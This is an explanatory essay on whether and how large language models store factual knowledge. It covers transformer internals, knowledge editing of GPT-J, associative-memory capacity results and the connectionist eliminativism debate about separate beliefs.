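# What it is for a neural network to know a fact

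## Facts, weights, belief and knowledge

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one word or part of a word at a time, and they answer many factual questions without consulting a database. Whatever makes this possible is in their weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Machine-learning researchers usually call it the model's knowledge, and since about 2020 they have built methods for changing it one item at a time. Whether "knowledge" is the right word, and whether there are separate items to change, depends partly on the mathematics of these networks and partly on an old question in the philosophy of mind about what it takes to believe something.

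The language model GPT-J, which has six billion weights, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed one matrix inside GPT-J, and the altered model placed the tower in Rome. Given a prompt about getting to the tower from Berlin, it produced directions for a train to Rome. Anyone who says that GPT-J used to know where the tower was and now believes something false assumes that the network held a belief about the tower, that the belief was separate enough to swap, and that it amounted to knowledge before the swap.

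### How a transformer predicts the next token

GPT-J is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. Before the network runs, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from a talk by Meng and colleagues, "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le". The network has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and that row is the token's starting vector. A vector here is an ordered list of numbers, and two vectors of the same length add entry by entry. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers that converts one vector into another by making each output entry a weighted sum of the input entries.

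From then on the network keeps one running vector at each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream, and give its length as hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes the running vectors as input and adds its result to them. Nothing overwrites the vector, though a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

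$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward layer. (Transformers also rescale the vectors before each step, which matters little here.)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes a score $\alpha_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, according to how well the vectors at the two positions match under matrices that training has set. The scores are positive and sum to one. The head then adds to the running vector at $i$ the sum

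$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \, W_{OV} \, h_j$$

in which the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what gets copied and the scores determine from where. Many papers call the $\alpha_{ij}$ "attention weights". The name is unfortunate, because the network computes them afresh for every text and they are not weights in the sense used here.

The feed-forward layer (many papers call it the MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately:

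$$m = W_{proj} \, \sigma(W_{fc} \, z)$$

Here $z$ is the incoming vector. The matrix $W_{fc}$ expands it, typically to four times its length. The simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately, and $W_{proj}$ brings the result back to the original length. The edit to GPT-J changed only the $W_{proj}$ matrix in one layer.

Because a feed-forward layer never combines two positions, attention has to bring "Eiffel" and "Tower" together and carry whatever the network computes about the tower forward to the word "in", where the prediction happens. In a formal statement of the architecture, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions.

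After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

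with LN for the rescaling. A surrounding program picks a token from this distribution, "Paris" for instance, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Training sets the weights by feeding the network text and comparing its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next. The weights are then adjusted slightly to reduce the error. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the text as billions of words from books, encyclopedias and the internet. No step marks sentences as true or false. The weights stay fixed after training, and *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) describes each complete setting of them as a particular algorithm for computing next-token probabilities. On that description, even a small edit to the weights gives the network a new algorithm for every text, even if few of its outputs noticeably change.

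Activations are the numbers a network computes for one input, including the running vectors, the attention scores, and the long list in the middle of a feed-forward layer. They are discarded afterward, so whatever a model retains about the Eiffel Tower between conversations must be in the weights.

### Facts, propositions, sentences and triples

"Fact" has at least two uses in this literature, as the Rome example shows. In the ordinary sense, a fact is how things are. It is a fact that the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, whether or not anyone has written it down, and there is no fact that it stands in Rome. Yet *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), a study of the text that edited models produce, lists "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as a "new fact", which it defines as information the system did not previously know. "Proposition" is a better name for what an editor tries to put into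 a model. A proposition is what someone believes or asserts, true or false, whatever sentence expresses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", two sentences that express one proposition.

Experimenters can give a network only sentences, not propositions, and they usually build the sentences from fact triples of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) established this method in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They took triples from sources such as Wikidata, wrote a template for each relation ("[S] was born in [O]"), blanked out the object and checked how highly the model ranked the right word. By their definition, a model knows (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". They found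 that some wordings of the same relation worked better than others, so they argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. That argument makes sense only if what a model knows is something other than the sentence. Meng and colleagues use the same idea when they test an edit. They check that the new answer also appears after paraphrases such as "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to", where a model that had only memorised a string of words would fail.

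A triple is closer to a proposition than a sentence is, but it cannot express everything a proposition can. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) gives (Tiger Woods, age, 45) as a fact that a model may know, but the triple has no date and is true for only one year. A fourth slot for the date would fix this case. Quantity is harder to add, since a triple has no place for "most", "only" or "at least two". When a subject has several correct objects, as when a musician plays several instruments, the triple does not show whether the object it names is the only one. Petroni and colleagues had to remove the other correct answers from the list of candidates before scoring, and performance on some many-to-many relations was still very poor.

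Collections of triples also lack negation. If (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) is absent, either the tower is elsewhere or nobody made the entry. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) inserted negations into its templates by hand for its experiments. Models of the day did badly on such tests. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, fell steeply when prompts contained negation words. These results no longer describe what models can do, but they remain a good reason not to conclude from a correct completion of "The tower is in" that a model has the proposition that the tower is in Paris, rather than a link between two names.

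Lastly, a triple does not record whether anyone is asserting it. A guidebook writer asserts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but a novelist may write that it is in Rome, a pupil may ask whether it is in Rome, and a teacher may quote a pupil's mistake. The triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) is the same in all three Rome cases, and networks are trained on text of all these kinds. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the corresponding point about the insides of a network in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active does not distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", and finding the whole proposition does not distinguish a belief from a goal or a supposition. He calls these different stances towards a proposition attitudes, and belief is the attitude of taking it to be true.

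### Storing, believing and knowing

Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the physical or numerical state that represents something, from its content, which is what it represents. Ink on a page, a state of someone's brain and some arrangement of weights could all have the content that the tower is in Paris. Unlike a proposition, a matrix has a size and a position in the network, and is neither true nor false. Someone who edits a network's weights changes the vehicle directly and knows exactly which numbers changed, but needs experiments and some argument to find out which contents changed with them.

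Vehicles and contents also don't have to correspond one to one. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it seems unlikely that each of these beliefs has its own entry in memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that a person stores one of these beliefs explicitly and holds the others implicitly, because the person can quickly infer them from it. A network could likewise give far more answers than it has stored items.

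A second distinction is between standing beliefs, which a person holds even when asleep or not using them, and occurrent beliefs, which are in use now. Chalmers locates a network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its standing attitudes in its weights. This seems right as far as it goes, though a prompt can also supply information that the weights never held. If the prompt contains the sentence "The tower moved to Lyon last year", a good model will continue as if the tower were in Lyon, but it will retain nothing about the move after the conversation ends.

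The weights store something, but so does an encyclopedia, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia has beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs generally respond to evidence, guide action and serve as fixed points in reasoning. A printed page does none of these. A language model is a less clear case, since it at least uses what it has stored to answer questions that its training text may never have contained. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) distinguishes believing from storing by studying beliefs *of* models, where earlier work had looked for knowledge *in* them.

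*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) presents a thought experiment about an encyclopedia written by three equal groups of people. One group believes one set of propositions, the second believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one unnamed author. A model trained on this encyclopedia would encode a great deal about which propositions go together, but its text would not express a coherent view of the world from one sample to the next. In real training text, style and context often reveal what sort of person is writing. Still, the example shows that rich information about what people say is not by itself a belief about who is right.

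Murray Shanahan takes a stricter view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, a model that predicts "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" has not thereby learned any truth about the world. The comparison shows that successful prediction is not enough for knowledge, but it leaves open whether there is more to find in a model that also gets the paraphrases and consequences right. His better argument is that the bare model, which only maps a sequence of tokens to probabilities, cannot check its words against anything outside them. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he adds that he never meant to rule out belief in systems built on such models. His claim is about when the word "belief" is apt, and he thinks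 it becomes more apt as a system gains sight, tools and a body. GPT-J, with only a program that samples tokens added to it, is near the bottom of that scale.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a blunter version of the worry, arguing that because training aims only at predicting tokens, any beliefs a model had would be about correlations between tokens. This inference is too hasty, because the trained weights could come to represent something other than what training rewards. One has to look inside the network to learn whether they do.

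Theories of belief differ on how much a system's internal workings matter. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an inner representation with that content, which plays a certain role in reasoning and action. Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a pattern of dispositions, such as being ready to assent to a claim, to rely on it and to be surprised if it proves false. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour as rational.

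On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. On this analysis, the edited GPT-J does not know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because the tower is in Paris. Yet the project page of Meng and colleagues describes the model as applying "new knowledge". An early version of their paper had "Factual Knowledge" in its title, but the final version has "Factual Associations", which is the safer term.

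Three questions remain about GPT-J before the edit, when its answer was true. The first is whether the weights hold something separate for each fact, so that there was one thing to find and replace. The second is whether that thing is a belief, or part of one. These two questions need separate answers because a dispositionalist could say that GPT-J had the belief even if the weights held nothing separate for it. The third is whether GPT-J, if it did believe that the tower was in Paris, also knew it.

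## How one weight matrix holds many facts

A table stores each fact in its own row, so deleting one row leaves the others unchanged. A network's weights can instead use distributed storage, in which each fact depends on many weights and each weight helps store many facts. Even a single matrix can store facts this way. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits this construction to Teuvo Kohonen, who described it in 1972. Theorists still use it as a minimal model of how language models recall facts.

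### Storing pairs in a sum

Suppose each item is a pair of vectors: a key $k_i$, which addresses the item, and a value $v_i$, which is the answer. The outer product $v_i k_i^T$ is the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is entry $a$ of the value times entry $b$ of the key. (Such a matrix has rank one, and Meng and colleagues' edit to GPT-J added a matrix of this form.) The memory is the sum over all items:

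$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

Multiplying $W$ by the key $k_j$ retrieves item $j$:

$$W k_j = v_j \,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies two keys entry by entry and adds up the results, so it measures how far they overlap. When the keys are orthonormal, each has a dot product of one with itself and zero with every other key, so recall with $k_j$ returns exactly $v_j$. When the keys overlap, recall also returns some of the value of every item whose key overlaps with $k_j$, which is called interference.

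Two dimensions are enough to show it. Let $(1, 0)$ be the key for the Eiffel Tower and $(0.6, 0.8)$ the key for the Space Needle in Seattle. Both have length one, but their dot product is 0.6. Let the values be $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, where the first entry counts towards "Paris" and the second towards "Seattle". Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} (1,\; 0) + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} (0.6,\; 0.8) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1.8 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

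Multiplying $W$ by the tower's key returns $(2, 1.8)$ instead of $(2, 0)$. The 1.8 is the Space Needle's 3 multiplied by the overlap of 0.6, so retrieving the first fact also retrieves part of the second.

The leak matters only if it stops the right token from getting the highest score. Here "Paris" still beats "Seattle" by 2 to 1.8. If the Space Needle's value had been $(0, 4)$, the leak would have been 2.4 and the answer would have been wrong, even though the entry for the tower was unchanged.

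For these two items, the matrix with rows $(2, -1.5)$ and $(0, 3.75)$ works better than the plain sum. It returns both values exactly because its negative entry cancels the leak. Training can find corrections like this, but a space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ linearly independent keys, so no matrix can return arbitrary values exactly for more than $d$ keys.

### What the weights leave open

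The same $W$ also splits into its two columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1.8 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1.8 \end{pmatrix} (1,\; 0) + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2.4 \end{pmatrix} (0,\; 1)$$

On this split, the memory holds the value $(2, 1.8)$ under the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(0, 2.4)$ under the key $(0, 1)$. These keys are orthonormal, so the two items don't interfere. Someone who had only the matrix's four numbers could not tell whether the two items originally stored in it interfere. There are infinitely many other splits, since any two perpendicular keys of length one will do. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of picking one split, gives keys of about $(0.76, 0.64)$ and $(-0.64, 0.76)$, although nobody stored anything under either.

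Single entries are no more informative. In the example, each row of $W$ belonged to one fact because each value lay along one axis. If the values were $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ instead, the top left entry would be 2.6, with 2 coming from the tower and 0.6 from the Space Needle, but you couldn't work out that split from the entry alone.

We can therefore read separate facts from the matrix if we know the keys, but not from the weights alone. In a transformer, the keys are activations from earlier layers, so changing those layers could change which facts the same matrix holds.

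In plain gradient descent, each training example changes a linear layer's weight matrix by the outer product of the layer's input vector and an error signal at its output. The finished matrix is therefore the starting matrix plus a long sum of outer products, which records the updates actually made during training. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to write any such layer as a function of its training data. Each term in the sum comes from a training example rather than a fact, so a thousand mentions of the Eiffel Tower leave a thousand terms, and nobody can recover them from the finished matrix.

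Another approach is to add requirements until only one split is left. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that the singular value decomposition cannot find a network's mechanisms when they overlap in the same dimensions, and proposes choosing the parts by what they do. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to a small language model with 67 million weights. They split its matrices into pieces that had to add up to the originals. As few pieces as possible should matter for any one input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output roughly the same. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in the text.

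With just those pieces switched on, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. A rank-one piece can also do more than one job, because several unrelated computations can add up to one rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty against this and still saw signs of pieces that did two unrelated things. Their detailed case studies concern pronouns and closing brackets, so we don't yet know whether facts about the world can be separated this way too. Every requirement except the first depends on what the network does on particular texts, so the method still can't read facts from the weights alone.

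### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Each feed-forward layer has a structure that invites one particular split. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) write the layer as

$$m = \sum_i \sigma(z \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, $W_{fc}$, and $v_i$ is a column of the second, $W_{proj}$. A row that matches the incoming vector $z$ switches on its column, and the layer adds up the columns, each weighted by how strongly its row matched. They call each pair of row and column a memory. Applied to $W_{proj}$, this is the column split from the worked example. There is a reason to prefer it here, since $\sigma$ treats each middle entry separately. Meng and colleagues chose differently. They treat the whole list of middle numbers as the key for one fact, so that a fact draws on many columns at once. Both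 readings are correct algebra, and they give different lists of what the matrix holds.

Geva and colleagues tested their interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 memories in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows. This is decent evidence that the keys respond to patterns people can recognise, though only one student labelled each key and nobody labelled random directions for comparison.

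None of the patterns they list is a fact. To see what the values held, they converted each value vector into scores over the vocabulary and compared its top token with the token that followed the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never agreed in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers they agreed up to 3.5 percent of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004 percent) but too low to suggest that the values simply store answers.

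The layers also combined many memories instead of picking out one. On 4,000 passages the model had not trained on, 10 to 50 percent of the memories in a layer were active at once. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every memory in it. When a memory's top token matched the layer's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of".

Later work has both strengthened and questioned this view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to find interpretable directions, and finds that the autoencoders offer little advantage. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a method designed for locating facts to study grammar. In BERT, it picked out one neuron for the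 singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The key-value form can't settle that dispute, because it fits any pair of vectors, whatever they represent.

### More features than dimensions

A single memory responds to several patterns, possibly because the network has too few dimensions to represent each one separately. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents by a direction in its vectors. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than $d$ features by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

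*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in a small network that squeezes $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If three features are represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart, any two of these directions have a dot product of $-0.5$. With $b$ at zero and only the first feature present, the scores are $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$ before ReLU and $(1, 0, 0)$ after it, so the features are recovered exactly. If the first two are present together, the scores before ReLU are $(0.5, 0.5, -1)$, and each of the two is recovered at half strength. Superposition therefore works better when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. In the toy networks, more sparsity led to more features sharing the space.

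A network can also drop some features entirely. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, reports a middle range in which the network does this and still lets the remaining features overlap. The remaining features can all be perpendicular only if there are no more of them than the $m$ available dimensions.

Superposition in this sense concerns activations, but it directly affects storage because the activations serve as keys. Two random unit vectors with 1,000 entries typically have a dot product of only about 0.03. A matrix can hold far more than 1,000 items under such keys if the right answer only has to outscore the wrong ones.

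### How many items fit

A $d \times d$ matrix can store only $d$ items when every key has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that with random keys and values, the plain sum of outer products stores a number of items proportional to $d^2$, the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. They proved a matching result for a two-layer feed-forward network. When they trained both kinds of memory, the number of items stored grew as predicted.

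Barnfield and colleagues have since found the exact limit for a single $d \times d$ matrix. For $n$ items with random Gaussian keys and values, perfect recall is possible if $d^2$ is above $2n \log n$ and impossible below it, as $n$ and $d$ grow large. Recall fails when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. If the vectors are scaled so that the right answer scores about 1, a wrong answer's score is a sum of small random contributions from all the other items, with a typical size of $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ times the typical size. Setting that equal to 1 gives $d^2 = 2n \log n$.

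The plain sum does worse, because leaks also push the right scores up and down. The lowest of the $n$ right scores falls about as far as the highest wrong score rises, so the typical leak must be half as large, which requires $d^2$ to be four times as large, at $8n \log n$. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently derived the same two formulas with methods from statistical physics. They also found that the better matrix keeps the right scores nearly equal, just above the highest wrong score. For $d = 1{,}000$, the formulas give about 46,000 items for the best matrix and 13,000 for the plain sum. These figures are rough, since the limit is exact only for very large matrices, and trained matrices stored somewhat more in simulations.

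Real keys are not random, so none of these numbers applies directly to GPT-J. The keys for two towers in Paris, for example, probably overlap more than random keys would. But stored facts still interfere with one another. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) found that in feed-forward layers built to store random facts, the margin between the right score and the best wrong one shrank as the number of facts grew. A good theoretical guarantee can also come with a poor constant factor. In the experiments of *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), the feed-forward construction of Nichani and colleagues lost much of its capacity as the number of facts rose relative to $d^2$, while layers trained by gradient descent did not.

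The theory also shows that many different matrices can store the same list of facts. Giorlandino and colleagues describe these matrices as forming a cone, which is wide when the list is short and narrows to a single direction as the list approaches the limit. Below the limit, two networks could give identical answers to every question but have quite different weights.

### Bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measure the capacity of a whole language model by counting the bits of knowledge it has stored. A choice between $N$ equally likely answers carries $\log_2 N$ bits. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a city of work determined by the employer. They then trained models from scratch on short biographies containing these facts. Because the facts were random, a model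 could not guess them and had to store them. With 200 possible birth cities, each person's birth city carries about 7.6 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the method, puts a whole biography at about 47.6 bits, excluding the name.

Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training lost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits cut the figure to 0.7. At 2 bits per weight, one biography takes the equivalent of 24 weights. This is an average and does not mean that a particular set of 24 weights stores that person's biography.

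The figure of 2 bits per weight depends on what the model has to store and how it trains. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven times as much useless text as biographies, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens and measured about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range from 2 to 4, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 with random labels and its own family of transformers. In all of these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

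Random facts are also the worst case for a model, because learning one doesn't help it learn another. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to replace those memories with general patterns. A bit count doesn't measure how many separate facts such a model holds, because the model may use one pattern to answer a thousand questions.

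### Three meanings of "distributed"

People who call storage in networks distributed may mean any of three things, and a network can have one without the others.

A fact may be *spread over many units*. If every key has a single 1, column $i$ of the matrix is the value $v_i$, and the matrix works as a lookup table. In a matrix with a thousand rows, each fact takes up a thousand weights, but none of them stores any other fact, so someone could replace one column without changing the others.

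Many facts may share the same weights. The philosopher Stephen Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, uses the term "superpositional storage" for networks in which many of the same units and weights help to recognise many different patterns. Some philosophers have argued that a network that stores information this way cannot have separate beliefs. Facts may share weights because of crowding, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Space Needle, or because they have something in common. Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified model that, before it learns individual facts, passes through a stage of training in which its answer depends only on the relation. At that stage, it responds to a question about any country's capital with capitals in general.

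Finally, a fact may be *duplicated in several places*, each of which could supply the answer if the others failed. Interference gives no reason to expect this, and the evidence for it is indirect. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store a full set of facts in either its attention matrices or its feed-forward layer, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with no feed-forward layers still came close to 2 bits per weight. Facts can therefore be stored in more than one kind of place, but neither result shows that a single model keeps two copies. If 8-bit weights hold 2 bits of knowledge each, a complete copy of that knowledge needs at least a quarter of the weights, so a model at capacity can hold at most four copies in separate weights.

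## Whether distributed storage leaves room for separate beliefs

People can forget where they put their keys without forgetting anything else. If a network stores each fact in weights that also store many others, it is hard to see how it could lose just one fact, or which part of it would have been the lost belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon based an argument on this difficulty in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), and philosophers of mind spent much of the next decade answering it.

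Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Eliminativists about belief hold that beliefs don't exist, and so that nobody has ever believed anything.

The argument has three premises:

1. In folk psychology, a belief is a functionally discrete state that has content and helps to cause behaviour and other beliefs.
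2. Networks of a certain kind store propositions without having any states like that.
3. If the right theory of memory has nothing in it that resembles beliefs as people conceive of them, the conclusion to draw is that there are no beliefs, and not merely that people were wrong about some of their properties.

It follows that if networks of this kind are the right models of human memory, there are no beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional claim. They thought it was too early to say whether the networks were good models, and they pointed out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can reject the networks instead. According to Ramsey's *Belief and cognitive architecture*, Jerry Fodor used the plausibility of symbol-processing models of the mind to defend the reality of beliefs, while Ramsey and Stich argued from connectionism to eliminativism.

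### What people take beliefs to be

Ramsey and colleagues call the first premise propositional modularity. Their example of discreteness is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They accept that beliefs can depend on one another. Nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars and refrigerators, and when someone tells Henry where the keys are, he may also conclude that they aren't in his jacket. But he may fail to draw that conclusion, and may even keep searching the bedroom.

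Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks this still needs a qualification. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. Strictly speaking, people gain and lose beliefs in small clusters. Egan accepts the premise with that correction, which seems right and barely weakens the argument.

The harder requirement is that a belief someone holds can affect their thinking or actions on one occasion and play no part on another. Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. People assume that there is normally a fact about which one he used, even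 though he held both. They think of desires in the same way. Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant. She can do both at the office, but perhaps only the second desire led her to go there today.

Finally, people generalise about those who share a belief. For example, someone who believes that snow in the mountains delays the train, and learns that there is snow there, will typically expect a late train. Philosophers call a description projectable if it can be used in lawlike generalisations like this one. "Believes that dogs have fur" is supposed to be projectable, so everyone who fits the description should have something psychologically important in common.

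Older models of memory met all these requirements easily. In semantic networks like those Collins and Quillian developed around 1970, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the rest. A search for an answer may finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws", in which case that proposition played no part in the answer.

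### Networks A and B

The second premise concerns only neural networks that meet three conditions. Their storage is widely distributed. Their hidden units, the ones between input and output, have no natural reading as symbols. And the modeller offers the network as a theory of thinking itself, in competition with symbolic theories, rather than as an account of how brains carry out a symbolic program.

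The last two conditions come from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he holds that the numbers in such a network correspond to fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. Stich's commentary on that paper, *From connectionism to eliminativism*, had already suggested that very radical conclusions would follow if such models worked across a broad range of psychology.

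Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn rejected the last condition. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that A has property F and B has property G can also think that A has G and B has F. Symbols with parts explain this, because one can recombine the parts. Networks without such parts could therefore describe at most how the symbols are implemented. If they are right, separate beliefs would exist at the level of the symbols, and the eliminativist argument would not apply.

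Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, answers them well. If a network whose states have no parts can implement symbols that have parts, perhaps it can also implement thoughts directly, with no symbols in between. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, traces the flaw in their argument to their underestimating how much distributed representation differs from the kind in which each unit stands for one thing.

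Ramsey and colleagues built a network to illustrate their point. Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Each input is a proposition encoded as 16 binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. "Dogs" is 11000011 and "have fur" is 00001111. They trained the network on 16 propositions, ten true ("Fish have gills") and six false ("Fish have fleas"), until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. Its output was then also correct for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

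The trained network consists of 68 connection weights and 5 biases, which are constants that it adds to the totals at the hidden and output units. Every answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer.

They then trained Network B in the same way on those sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". B differs from A in many places, and no part of the difference can be identified as the belief about eggs. Both networks hold that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on a few more or fewer propositions. Yet they say these networks share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe. People who believe that dogs have fur are supposed to form a natural kind, but the corresponding networks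 form only a "chaotically disjunctive set".

The differences between Networks A and B don't show how much of A someone would have to change to add the belief about eggs. Ramsey and colleagues trained B as a separate network instead of adding a proposition to A, and two networks trained from different random starting weights would normally differ throughout even if they were trained on exactly the same propositions.

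In fact, changing four weights would be enough. The code for "have eggs" is 11001000, and its first two digits switch on input units 9 and 10, which are off in all sixteen of the original propositions. No change to the weights leading from those units can affect any of the original answers. The total input to hidden unit $j$ is $\sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$, where $x_i$ is the $i$th digit, and "have gills" switches on only units 15 and 16 in the predicate half. Suppose we set

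$$w_{j,9} = w_{j,15} + w_{j,16} - w_{j,10} - w_{j,13}$$

for each of the four hidden units. Then "have eggs" contributes exactly what "have gills" contributes, and the network accepts "Fish have eggs" as firmly as it accepts "Fish have gills". It also rejects "Cats have eggs", because it rejects "Cats have gills".

This depends on an accident of the coding, and it would not work for a new proposition made entirely from old words. It also adds a general way of handling propositions about eggs, rather than one isolated belief. Still, the addition leaves everything else in place, and this network was supposed to show that such additions were impossible.

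### Where else the beliefs might be

Ramsey and colleagues consider three ways in which a network like theirs might contain separate beliefs after all.

A network might store separate beliefs in a code that nobody has found yet. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone looking at the memory addresses could not tell where it was. Yet a person who understood the system could erase that sentence without changing any other. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no argument against such a code in networks, and that finding one would leave their case "seriously undermined". They reply only that critics must give some reason to expect one. That was a fair reply in 1990, but it means that their second premise depended on what later research would find.

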